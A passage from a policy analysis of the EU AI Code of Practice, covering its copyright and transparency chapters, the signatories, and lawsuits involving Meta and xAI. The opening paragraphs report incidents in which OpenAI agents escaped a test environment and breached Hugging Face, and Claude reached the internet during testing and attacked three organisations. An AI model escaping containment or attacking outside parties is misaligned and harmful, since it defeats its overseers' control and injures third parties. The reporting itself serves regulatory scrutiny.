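On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

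The cause was a set of security incidents that the companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission increased the pressure in stages, starting with dialogue and leaving formal powers for later, as it had said it would do with everyone. In September it said that it was in close contact with both companies. In October Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent them requests for information. The office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they had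 affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, as Uuk reports.

A signature therefore does not protect a company from investigation after a serious incident, and the Commission never promised that it would. But the two cases are poor evidence of what signing is worth when there has been no incident, because incidents drew the Commission's attention in both. A fair test would compare a signatory with a non-signatory after similar incidents. Meta comes closest, since Borak lists its models among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the August requests. The reported plans for investigations concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, so staying outside the Code appears to have done Meta no harm here. However, its incident may have been less serious, and the Commission may be questioning Meta without having said so.

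The legal dispute also concerns the Act more than the Code. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether that exemption covers a model that escapes during testing. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

In such a dispute, a signature may even be a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised specific safety measures, and the AI Office can check whether they kept those promises. A company that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue about what the few lines of Article 55 require. But if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic, it would have to take their commitments into account, and the size of the fine might give the first indication of what those commitments are worth.

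## The copyright chapter

Copyright is the only subject xAI named when it accused the EU of overreach. The accusation is fairly easy to check because the chapter has only five measures to compare with Article 53 of the AI Act and the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

### The exception that permits AI training

Training a language model involves copying text as developers collect it in a dataset, format it and process it. This is generally illegal without a licence unless a copyright exception applies (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a general defence that judges apply case by case. The EU instead has specific exceptions for text and data mining, which the 2019 directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

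Article 3 of the directive covers mining for scientific research, while Article 4 allows mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. Article 4 applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightholder has not reserved the right to mine it. For works on the open web, a machine-readable reservation is enough. A developer may therefore mine a freely available news article without asking or paying, until the publisher opts out.

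A rightholder can sue a developer in a national court for copying a work in breach of the copyright directive, and the Commission can separately fine a developer that lacks the adequate copyright policy Article 53 requires. Following the Code helps only with the Commission's enforcement of Article 53. According to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, following it "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law, so a signatory could carry out all five measures and still lose a copyright suit.

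### The policy document and the complaints contact

Measure 1.1, one of two administrative measures, commits signatories to describing their copyright policy in a single document, keeping it up to date, implementing it and assigning responsibility for it within the organisation. Since Article 53 already requires a policy, the measure adds little more than a format. Publishing a summary of the policy is optional.

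Measure 1.5 requires a contact point for rightholders and a way for them to complain electronically. The company must deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless they are plainly unfounded or repeat an earlier one. Neither Article 53 nor the mining exception requires any of this, but it would probably not have been expensive for either company. Meta has long handled copyright complaints about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and so has X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. Complaints about crawlers and training data would take different expertise, but the measure covers only complaints that a company has broken its commitments under the chapter.

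### Paywalls and piracy sites

Measure 1.2 concerns crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and copy them. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls and other technical barriers. For crawling inside the EU, this promise adds almost nothing to existing law. EU law has required protection against such circumvention since 2001, and the mining exception covers only works that the developer can lawfully access.

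Signatories also promise to keep their crawlers away from piracy sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as infringing copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. An EU website is supposed to link to the official lists. The 2019 directive has no such blocklist, but a developer that copied a novel from a piracy site would find it hard to show lawful access. The Code requires less than the law in one respect, because it does not cover an obvious piracy site that no court or authority has yet listed.

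Blocking a list of web addresses takes little effort. The larger burden is losing the text on those sites, which matters only to a company that would otherwise have used it.

### Rights reservations

Article 53 already requires companies to find and respect reservations, and Measure 1.3 specifies which signals they must follow. The main one is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Reputable search engines have followed these files since the 1990s.

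Robots.txt controls crawling of a particular website, so it doesn't protect copies of a work posted elsewhere. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers but a blog reposts one of its articles, a crawler that obeys every robots.txt file can still collect the copy on the blog. Many rightholders therefore want metadata embedded in the photograph or song file itself, where it would stay with the work when people copied it. Measure 1.3 leaves room for this. Signatories must also follow other machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that are state of the art, widely used by rightholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level.

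A company that signed in July 2025 was thus promising to obey protocols that nobody had yet chosen. This lends some support to Kaplan's complaint about "legal uncertainties", although he did not mention it. But a company outside the Code faces at least as much uncertainty, because Article 53 names no protocols. A signatory that dislikes the eventual list can also withdraw.

So far the open-ended part has placed little burden on signatories. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, reports that the Commission asked for views on possible protocols in early 2026 and hoped to reach agreement in two workshops. Participants disagreed so widely at the first, in June, that the Commission delayed the second.

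Measure 1.3 also adds some smaller provisions that are in neither law. Companies must publish information about their crawlers and how they respect reservations, and offer rightholders automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed. Companies with search engines are "encouraged" to ensure that opting out of AI training does not harm a site's place in search results. This concerns Google, which signed the code, far more than Meta or xAI.

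### Infringing outputs

The accusation of over-reach is stronger against Measure 1.4, which covers a model's outputs rather than its training data. It requires companies to adopt "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Companies must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation.

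The Code's measure on infringing outputs requires signatories to build safeguards into their models, even when a different company builds the product that people use. Neither Article 53 nor the text and data mining exception contains such a duty. The only task Article 53 specifies for a copyright policy is respecting rights holders' reservations, and the exception concerns copying for analysis. One can still argue that the duty to have a copyright policy already extends to outputs, because a model that reproduces a novel may well infringe copyright.

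Such safeguards are harder to provide when a company releases open weights, as Meta did. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter the answers. Once anyone can download a model, users can remove the filter, so the developer has to prevent memorisation during training, for example by deleting duplicate texts from the dataset. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that the largest models it tested had not memorised most books. A duty to prevent such copying could therefore have required real work from Meta, though probably on a small share of the training data. Mistral, which also releases open weights, accepted the measure.

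### What changed after the third draft

The experts published their third draft in March 2025, after Kaplan had called an earlier version unworkable. Compared with *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), the final chapter contains one large concession to companies and several changes against them.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
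|---|---|---|
| Datasets obtained from others | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Listed piracy sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude them | Exclude them |
| Opt-out protocols other than robots.txt | Best efforts to identify and follow them | Identify and follow them |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards against infringing copies of training content |
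| Open-source models | No duty to prohibit infringing uses | Warn users in the documentation |
| Complaints | Provide a way to submit them | Provide a way to submit them, and act on them within a reasonable time |

The dropped commitment concerned the common practice of training on data that somebody else has crawled, such as the archive of the non-profit Common Crawl. The draft asked developers only to check the supplier's website or send an enquiry, and it expressly ruled out a work-by-work review, so complying would have taken little effort. An unfavourable answer might have caused more difficulty, because the developer would then have known that its data included works whose owners had opted out. The final text does not require developers to ask, but it leaves them liable under copyright law for what others collected.

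A smaller concession concerned robots.txt. The draft bound companies to any later version of the standard, while the final text binds them only to versions that the standard's makers show to be technically feasible.

Elsewhere, "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" became unconditional commitments. A company that has promised reasonable efforts can defend itself by showing that it tried, but one that has promised to exclude a site breaks that promise if its crawler visits the site. xAI complained about copyright after these changes, so it was not only objecting to earlier drafts.

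### Whether EU rules reach training in America

So far the comparison has assumed that EU copyright law applies to the training. For Meta and xAI that is doubtful, because they train their main models largely in the United States.

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying done there. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI through the Rome II Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's law governs such disputes. The law of the place of training applies, so a developer can move its training to a country with lenient copyright law. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a developer that does all its copying and training elsewhere and only offers the finished model in the EU doesn't infringe the EU copyright directive's rules on text and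 data mining.

Under recital 106 of the AI Act's preamble, any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty regardless of where the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by applying lower standards abroad. But a recital only helps judges interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself.

Wolters Kluwer reports that Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the group that drafted the copyright chapter, calls the two positions "minimalist" and "maximalist". The minimalist position treats copyright as territorial, so the mining rules do not apply to training abroad. The maximalist position extends the AI Act's duty to such training regardless of territoriality.

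The chapter leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts. But its crawling commitments cover the training of a signatory's models, with no exception for work done outside the EU. A company that signs therefore promises to respect European opt-outs even when it trains in the United States, whether or not the law requires it to.

The added cost of signing therefore depends heavily on recital 106. Suppose that respecting opt-outs costs a company 20, mostly in lost text, and that the rest of its copyright work costs 5. Following the Code then costs C = 25. If the maximalists are right, complying without the Code also costs L = 25, and signing adds nothing. If the minimalists are right, a company that trains only in the United States can comply for L = 5, and signing adds 20. Leaving out text to respect European opt-outs would affect the company's business everywhere, because developers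 generally train one model for the whole world.

This is the strongest support for xAI's charge, and it also fits Meta's complaint about uncertainty. A month before the Code appeared, MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) covered a report by the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, which warned that a mismatch between the AI Act and copyright law could undermine legal certainty. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, likewise finds that the conflict creates uncertainty for developers outside the EU. But refusing the Code does not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the Act. A company that refuses does remain free to argue that the Act does not cover its training in America. That freedom could be valuable, but Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though they could have made the same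 argument.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on how the mining exception applies to generative AI or on the training of models abroad. Its first case on generative AI came from a court in Budapest, where Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, is suing Google over the chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026.

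Like Company says that Google used its articles to train Gemini's models and reproduced them in answers. Like Company relies on press publishers' special right over online use of their publications and does not claim copyright in the articles (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, and he does not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. He still gave his view, for completeness, that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

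Szpunar set limits that closely resemble the Code's. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he says developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books), or circumvent technical protection. He accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, and a reservation in a website's terms of use might also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. On this view, most of Measures 1.2 and 1.3 restates what the law requires of anyone who trains in the EU, and the law may recognise more kinds of opt-out than the Code names.

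The opinion also gives some support to Measure 1.4. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for unlawful reuse of press articles if the reuse is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it. But he was discussing articles that a chatbot fetches from the web to answer a question, while the Code's measure concerns text that a model learned in training.

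Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, separately considers whether EU law can protect rightholders against training outside the Union. He includes this among the questions he calls hypothetical, and warns that some of his views on those are provisional. The Court's press release reports his conclusion on the mining exception but none on training abroad. If the judges follow his advice and dismiss the training questions, their judgment will leave both disputes open. They have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment.

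The opinion came more than fifteen months after Meta and xAI decided, so neither could have relied on it. In July 2025 a company could reasonably doubt whether the mining exception covered generative AI at all. That doubt was a reason to worry about European copyright law but not about the Code, because signing the Code did not change which exceptions a company could use in court.

### Rightholders and industry on the chapter

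Many rightholders think the chapter requires too little. On 30 July 2025, the day before xAI's announcement, a coalition of European organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers issued a joint statement on the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for the training-content summary. The coalition said that the Commission had largely ignored its proposals and that the result did not provide the protection promised in the AI Act.

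They have several grounds for complaint. The chapter does not require companies to pay for the works they mine, it dropped the duty to ask about other people's datasets, and it lets companies keep their copyright policies private. It also depends on opting out, which can be risky for a small publisher. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) points to a passage in which Szpunar accepts that blocking a crawler may affect how a site appears in search engines. Schrepel concludes that a publisher who blocks Google's chatbot risks losing the search traffic that brings most of its readers, while Google can use another publisher's articles.

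Some politicians want a stricter law. The slides *Copyright and wrong* summarise a report by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, which makes two proposals. A company that fails its transparency duties would have to prove that it did not train on protected works, and EU duties would apply to every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. The second proposal would write the maximalist position into law, so a company that refused the Code to avoid European opt-outs would gain nothing.

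Scholars disagree about where stricter rules would lead. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in *Like Company* could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by non-European multinationals, without solving the problems of creators' consent and fair distribution of revenue.

Industry's case rests on the cost of following many different opt-outs. De Champris writes for a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google. He accepts robots.txt as robust and universal, but objects to other protocols that the Commission might add. One, the TDM Reservation Protocol, came from French publishers and is not a formal standard. Another embeds instructions in the metadata of media files, but people can alter metadata, websites routinely remove it, and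 it does not reliably show who owns a work. He argues that requiring companies to follow these protocols would raise their costs without protecting rightholders well. His objection to possible additions implies that the industry could accept the chapter's central requirement.

The amount of text at stake depends on which signals count. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, but more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. If courts adopted Szpunar's suggestion about terms of use, developers could lose much more text than they would by obeying robots.txt alone, and the loss would come from copyright law instead of the Code.

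Technical coordination may make opt-outs easier to find and read. In November 2026, Cornelißen reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, all signatories, intended to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training.

### The suits against Meta

Meta had a more immediate reason to be careful about copyright promises. In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and another author sued it in California for training Llama on their books, and other authors joined later. Documents from the case showed that Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries. The plaintiffs' lawyers said it downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes through one of these libraries, Anna's Archive. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file often upload parts of it to others at the same time.

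On 25 June 2025, three weeks before Meta refused the Code, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training Llama on the thirteen authors' books was fair use. He stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and had not shown that Llama harmed the market for their books, and he thought training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. Their claim that Meta had unlawfully distributed books while using BitTorrent was still before the court when Kaplan announced Meta's decision.

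European law might treat the same downloads more harshly. The mining exception requires lawful access, and Szpunar would exclude shadow libraries from it. In March 2025 three French associations of publishers and authors sued Meta in Paris for copyright infringement and economic parasitism (profiting unfairly from someone else's work). They demanded that Meta remove the datasets it had made from their members' books. That suit was also pending in July 2025. Meta can answer that the copying took place in America, so the dispute over territory may matter more to the French case than anything in the Code.

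The Code barely addresses the conduct at the centre of these suits. Measure 1.2 applies to web crawling, not to downloading a library through BitTorrent. The commitment dropped after the third draft would have added little, since it concerned whether other parties' crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. Signing would not have required Meta to delete its old datasets or admit that making them was wrong.

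Meta also resists paying European publishers in disputes that do not concern AI training. Some of its subsidiaries are contesting a Belgian law on payments for online content, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). But Google subsidiaries are contesting the same law, so opposing such payments does not predict whether a company will refuse the Code.

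### xAI's data and the suit against it

xAI has a source of text that most competitors lack, the posts on X. Since November 2024, X's terms have expressly allowed it to use what people post to train AI. The copyright chapter does not affect such agreements, so this part of xAI's training data should be cheaper to use under the Code than text crawled from other sites. The licence has a gap, because users cannot give X rights that they do not own. If somebody posts a newspaper's photograph without permission, X's terms do not bind the newspaper.

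The main European dispute over these posts concerns privacy. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court for using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed not to use the posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August. The regulator opened a further inquiry in April 2025. The Code's copyright chapter would not have affected this dispute.

xAI also trains on the public web, where opt-outs apply. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued xAI, Meta and four other AI companies in California, alleging that they had trained on pirated books. It was reportedly the first copyright suit over AI training to name xAI, and it came nearly five months after xAI had declined the copyright chapter.

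### How a signature could matter in court

Signing could help a company's opponents in several ways. Signatories "acknowledge" that EU copyright law requires prior consent unless an exception applies, and that the mining exception requires lawful access. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* remarks on this unusual wording. A French publisher could quote the acknowledgement against a signatory that had downloaded pirated books. Its value would be limited, because the wording largely repeats the directive and the company could still argue that American law governs what it did.

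Specific promises are more useful to a company's opponents than vague ones. If a company commits to excluding listed piracy sites and its crawler visits one anyway, a claimant can point to the broken commitment as evidence of carelessness. Under EU consumer law, it can also be misleading for a company to advertise that it follows a code and then break a firm, verifiable promise in it.

The greatest danger in American courts may be the records a company creates, because those courts can order it to hand over large numbers of internal documents. A complaints system produces a dated record of what rightholders told the company and how it responded, which could help to show that the company knew of a problem. A company that refuses to sign the Code avoids some of these records, but it still creates others when it explains its copyright policy to the AI Office.

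No public evidence shows that any of this worried Meta or xAI, and neither company's announcement mentioned litigation. Meta did not name copyright in its refusal, although it faced serious copyright suits. xAI did name copyright, but it had no known suit over training data at the time. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic were also facing copyright claims in July 2025, and all four signed the chapter.

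## The transparency chapter and the training-data summary

xAI attacked the Code's copyright terms by name, but it also declined the transparency chapter, which it never mentioned. This chapter is short and mostly administrative. It covers the two documentation duties in Article 53, towards the authorities and towards companies that build on the model.

### Who sees which facts

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has three measures. Signatories promise to have the documentation ready when they place a model on the EU market, update it, and keep old versions until ten years after that date. They promise to provide the documentation to those entitled to it and publish contact details for requests. They also promise to check its quality and protect it from unintended changes.

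A company can record the facts in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, an appendix to the chapter, or in its own document covering the same items. The form's recommended lengths for written answers total about 3,000 words, including 20 for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process.

Each item has boxes showing who may see it, and the level of detail often depends on the recipient:

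| Fact about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Broad sources of data, such as crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
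| How the company obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

Companies that build on the model receive their part of the documentation without having to ask. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, a signatory must supply it within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The signatory may still protect its trade secrets.

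The AI Office receives documents only when it requests them. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. The signatory must answer by the date in the request. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential and to protect the documents from cyberattack. These safeguards are in the Act, so they also protect companies that have not signed.

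### What the form adds to the Act's annexes

Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, and it covers almost every item on the form. It already requires the number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the number of data points, how the provider obtained its data, the computation used in training and the model's energy consumption. Annex XII has a shorter list of what the provider must tell companies that build on the model.

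The form does add some details. It has a field for evidence that a copy of the model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, and another for any earlier models the company derived this one from. Annex XI refers only generally to measures for detecting unsuitable data, while the form gives examples of such data, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The form also specifies how precise the numbers must be. None of this looks expensive for a company that has just spent tens of millions of euros or more on training a model.

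The form is more lenient than the law in one respect. Under Annex XII, developers must tell companies that build on their model how many parameters it has, but the form gives those companies only a range, the highest being "more than one trillion". A developer that wants to keep its parameter count secret could therefore be better off signing.

The promise to keep documents for ten years adds little for xAI, because Article 54 already requires a foreign provider's EU representative to keep them that long. It may add something for Meta, which offers its models in Europe through an Irish subsidiary and so needs no such representative. The 14-day deadline for answering customers' questions is the clearest addition, since the Act sets no deadline for this.

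A company can also fill in the form without signing the code, because the Commission has published it. It would then do nearly the same work as a signatory, and would still have to explain to the AI Office why its documentation was adequate. Signing this chapter therefore adds almost no burden, and may reduce it for some companies.

### The open-source exemption and Llama

The transparency chapter's measures do not apply to open-source models that meet the Act's conditions, unless the models pose systemic risk. In principle, this exemption should have mattered a good deal to Meta, which was still the best-known American developer of open-weight models in July 2025.

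Meta could hardly use the open-source exemption. The licence for Llama 3.1 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines cite limits based on the number of users as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a licence. Meta could have changed its licence, but that would have helped only with its smaller models. The 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which is below the threshold for systemic risk. The largest version was well above the threshold, so no licence could have exempted it from the documentation duties.

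The 14-day deadline might be more of a nuisance for developers of open weights than for others. OpenAI knows which companies pay for access to its models and already has staff to help them. Anyone can download Llama and build a product on it, so Meta could receive questions from thousands of companies that pay it nothing. This partly supports Meta's complaint in February 2025 about hurdles for open-source models. But Meta could answer many of these questions by publishing its documentation, and Mistral signed the chapter despite facing the same problem.

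Secrecy about its models is a poor explanation for Meta's refusal of this chapter. When it released Llama 3.1, Meta published the number of parameters, the approximate number of training tokens, the computation and the processor time. Under the chapter's form, only the AI Office would receive the exact values of most of these figures. Meta was much less open about where the training data came from.

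The open-source argument has also weakened since 2025. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in its new flagship series, without open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### The Commission's template for training data

Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, whereas most of the documentation is not public. The summary is meant to make training data more transparent and help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

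The Commission's template has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model, and gives the amount of training data in broad bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the top band includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters.

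In the next part, the provider states whether it used public datasets, licensed works, other private datasets, crawled websites, its users' data or synthetic data (text and images made by AI), and describes each. The last part covers how the provider respects rights reservations and removes illegal content. The provider also states there whether it has signed the Code.

The most revealing item is probably the list of crawled websites. Developers must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. A publisher could use the list to check whether a developer had crawled its site, and a competitor could use it to find useful data. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope soon after the template appeared.

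Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the summary, welcomed the template's categories of data but not its level of detail. It complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had replaced precise figures with approximate ranges. According to Maynard, the Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" that balances transparency against trade secrets.

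### What Meta and xAI have published

Signing the Code did not make companies publish their training-data summaries promptly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral, all signatories, had released new models in the EU without a meaningful summary. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the companies that had still published no summary in March 2026.

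Many summaries then appeared shortly before August 2026, when fines became possible. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, six days before the model entered the EU market. xAI published another for its voice model on 29 July. The company, by then renamed SpacexAI, updated the Grok summary on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is also dated 8 July, three months after that model entered the EU market. It is the second version, and the date of the first is unclear. Meta published a separate summary for Muse Image, dated the day before that model's European release. In the summaries for their main models, both companies answer no to the question about signing the Code.

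The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and for usefulness to readers. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* allows a comparison with OpenAI, which signed the whole Code:

| | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, Grok 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
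| Signed the transparency chapter | No | No | Yes |
| Text used in training | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Used all six main kinds of source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grade for transparency | C | C | C+ |
| Grade for usefulness | D+ | C | D+ |

The differences are small, and the signatories' own grades range from top marks for the French company Pleias to a D and an F for Microsoft's Phi-4. The 2025 transparency index is similarly mixed, with xAI in its lowest group alongside Mistral.

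Meta was open about user data but vague about public datasets and the websites it crawled. It acknowledged training on Facebook and Instagram data, and AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), the lab's separate page on the model, gives Meta's section on user data 86% for transparency. The section on public datasets scored only 32%, because Meta named none. In the field for the most relevant websites it crawled, Meta only referred readers to its page for web developers, and it used the same page to answer the question about rights reservations.

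xAI's first version was similarly thin on copyright, but the August version contains more. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) says that the company respects instructions not to train on crawled content. It also says that the company uses the US Trade Representative's list of piracy markets as a signal when it decides which sites to exclude. Both practices resemble commitments in the copyright chapter that xAI declined, though using a list as a signal is weaker than promising to exclude every site on it. If the description is accurate, following the copyright chapter would have required less change at xAI by 2026 than its complaint of over-reach suggests.

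According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), neither company provided the list of domain names, nor did any signatory whose summary the lab had found by early August. This suggests that most of these developers find naming websites burdensome, but that burden can't explain why only some refused to sign the Code.

The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none, all of them from signatories. The list is probably incomplete for companies outside the Code, because it includes no Chinese models even though the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese developer in August. It therefore doesn't show that non-signatories comply better. In early December the lab's catalogue also had no entry for Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October, so the record for Meta's newest models is less clear than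 for Muse Spark.

### xAI's suit against California

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and the dates of collection. xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, five months after declining the Code's transparency chapter.

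xAI's main argument against the California law is that it forces the company to give up trade secrets, which xAI calls an unconstitutional taking of its property. The company told the court that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its complaint says that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it too, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

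California replies that the law requires only general, factual descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the state says the information helps people compare AI systems and understand their possible biases. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting transparency laws, argues that such laws weaken large technology companies' control over information about how their systems work.

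On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as likely commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection than most other speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him faulting xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning, but this was not enough to suspend the law.

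xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remained in force. Even a win for xAI at this stage would only suspend the law temporarily, because the courts have yet to decide whether it is constitutional.

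The suit is good evidence that xAI dislikes public disclosure more than its competitors do. Suing a state costs money and attracts attention. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures instead of going to court. Hostility to the EU cannot explain the suit, because it was filed elsewhere.

However, xAI has also sued over a state law unrelated to disclosure. In July 2026 it challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images (ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, 2026). It may therefore object to state regulation in general, not only to disclosure. xAI posted a California disclosure in broad terms while it was suing, and published its EU summaries without a known legal challenge.

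### Whether secrecy explains xAI's refusal

xAI's trade-secret argument fits the transparency chapter poorly. In California, the company objects to telling the public, and therefore its competitors, which datasets it uses. The chapter does not require a list of datasets. The description of how a company obtained its data goes only to authorities, on request and under a duty of confidentiality, while companies that build on the model learn little more than broad categories. The EU disclosure most like California's is the training-content summary, which xAI had to publish anyway.

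Some worry about confidentiality would still be reasonable, since documents can leak and a precise form leaves less room for vague answers. But Annex XI already entitles the AI Office to most of the same facts. By signing the Code's safety and security chapter, xAI also accepted the documentation that the Act requires specifically for models with systemic risk, such as descriptions of how a company evaluates and adapts its model.

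Alternatively, xAI may not have intended to prepare full documentation until the AI Office could demand it. Signing in July 2025 would then have added to its burden by bringing forward work that could otherwise wait a year. By September 2026, the advantage of waiting had largely disappeared, but xAI had still not signed.

xAI may have declined the transparency chapter because signing it offered too little benefit. Because xAI declined the copyright chapter, it would have to explain its compliance with part of Article 53 to the AI Office anyway, so signing the transparency chapter would have saved it only some of that work. Even if this benefit exceeded the added burden of signing, a small loss of political goodwill, or of consistency with xAI's public attack on the Act's "other parts", could have outweighed the difference.

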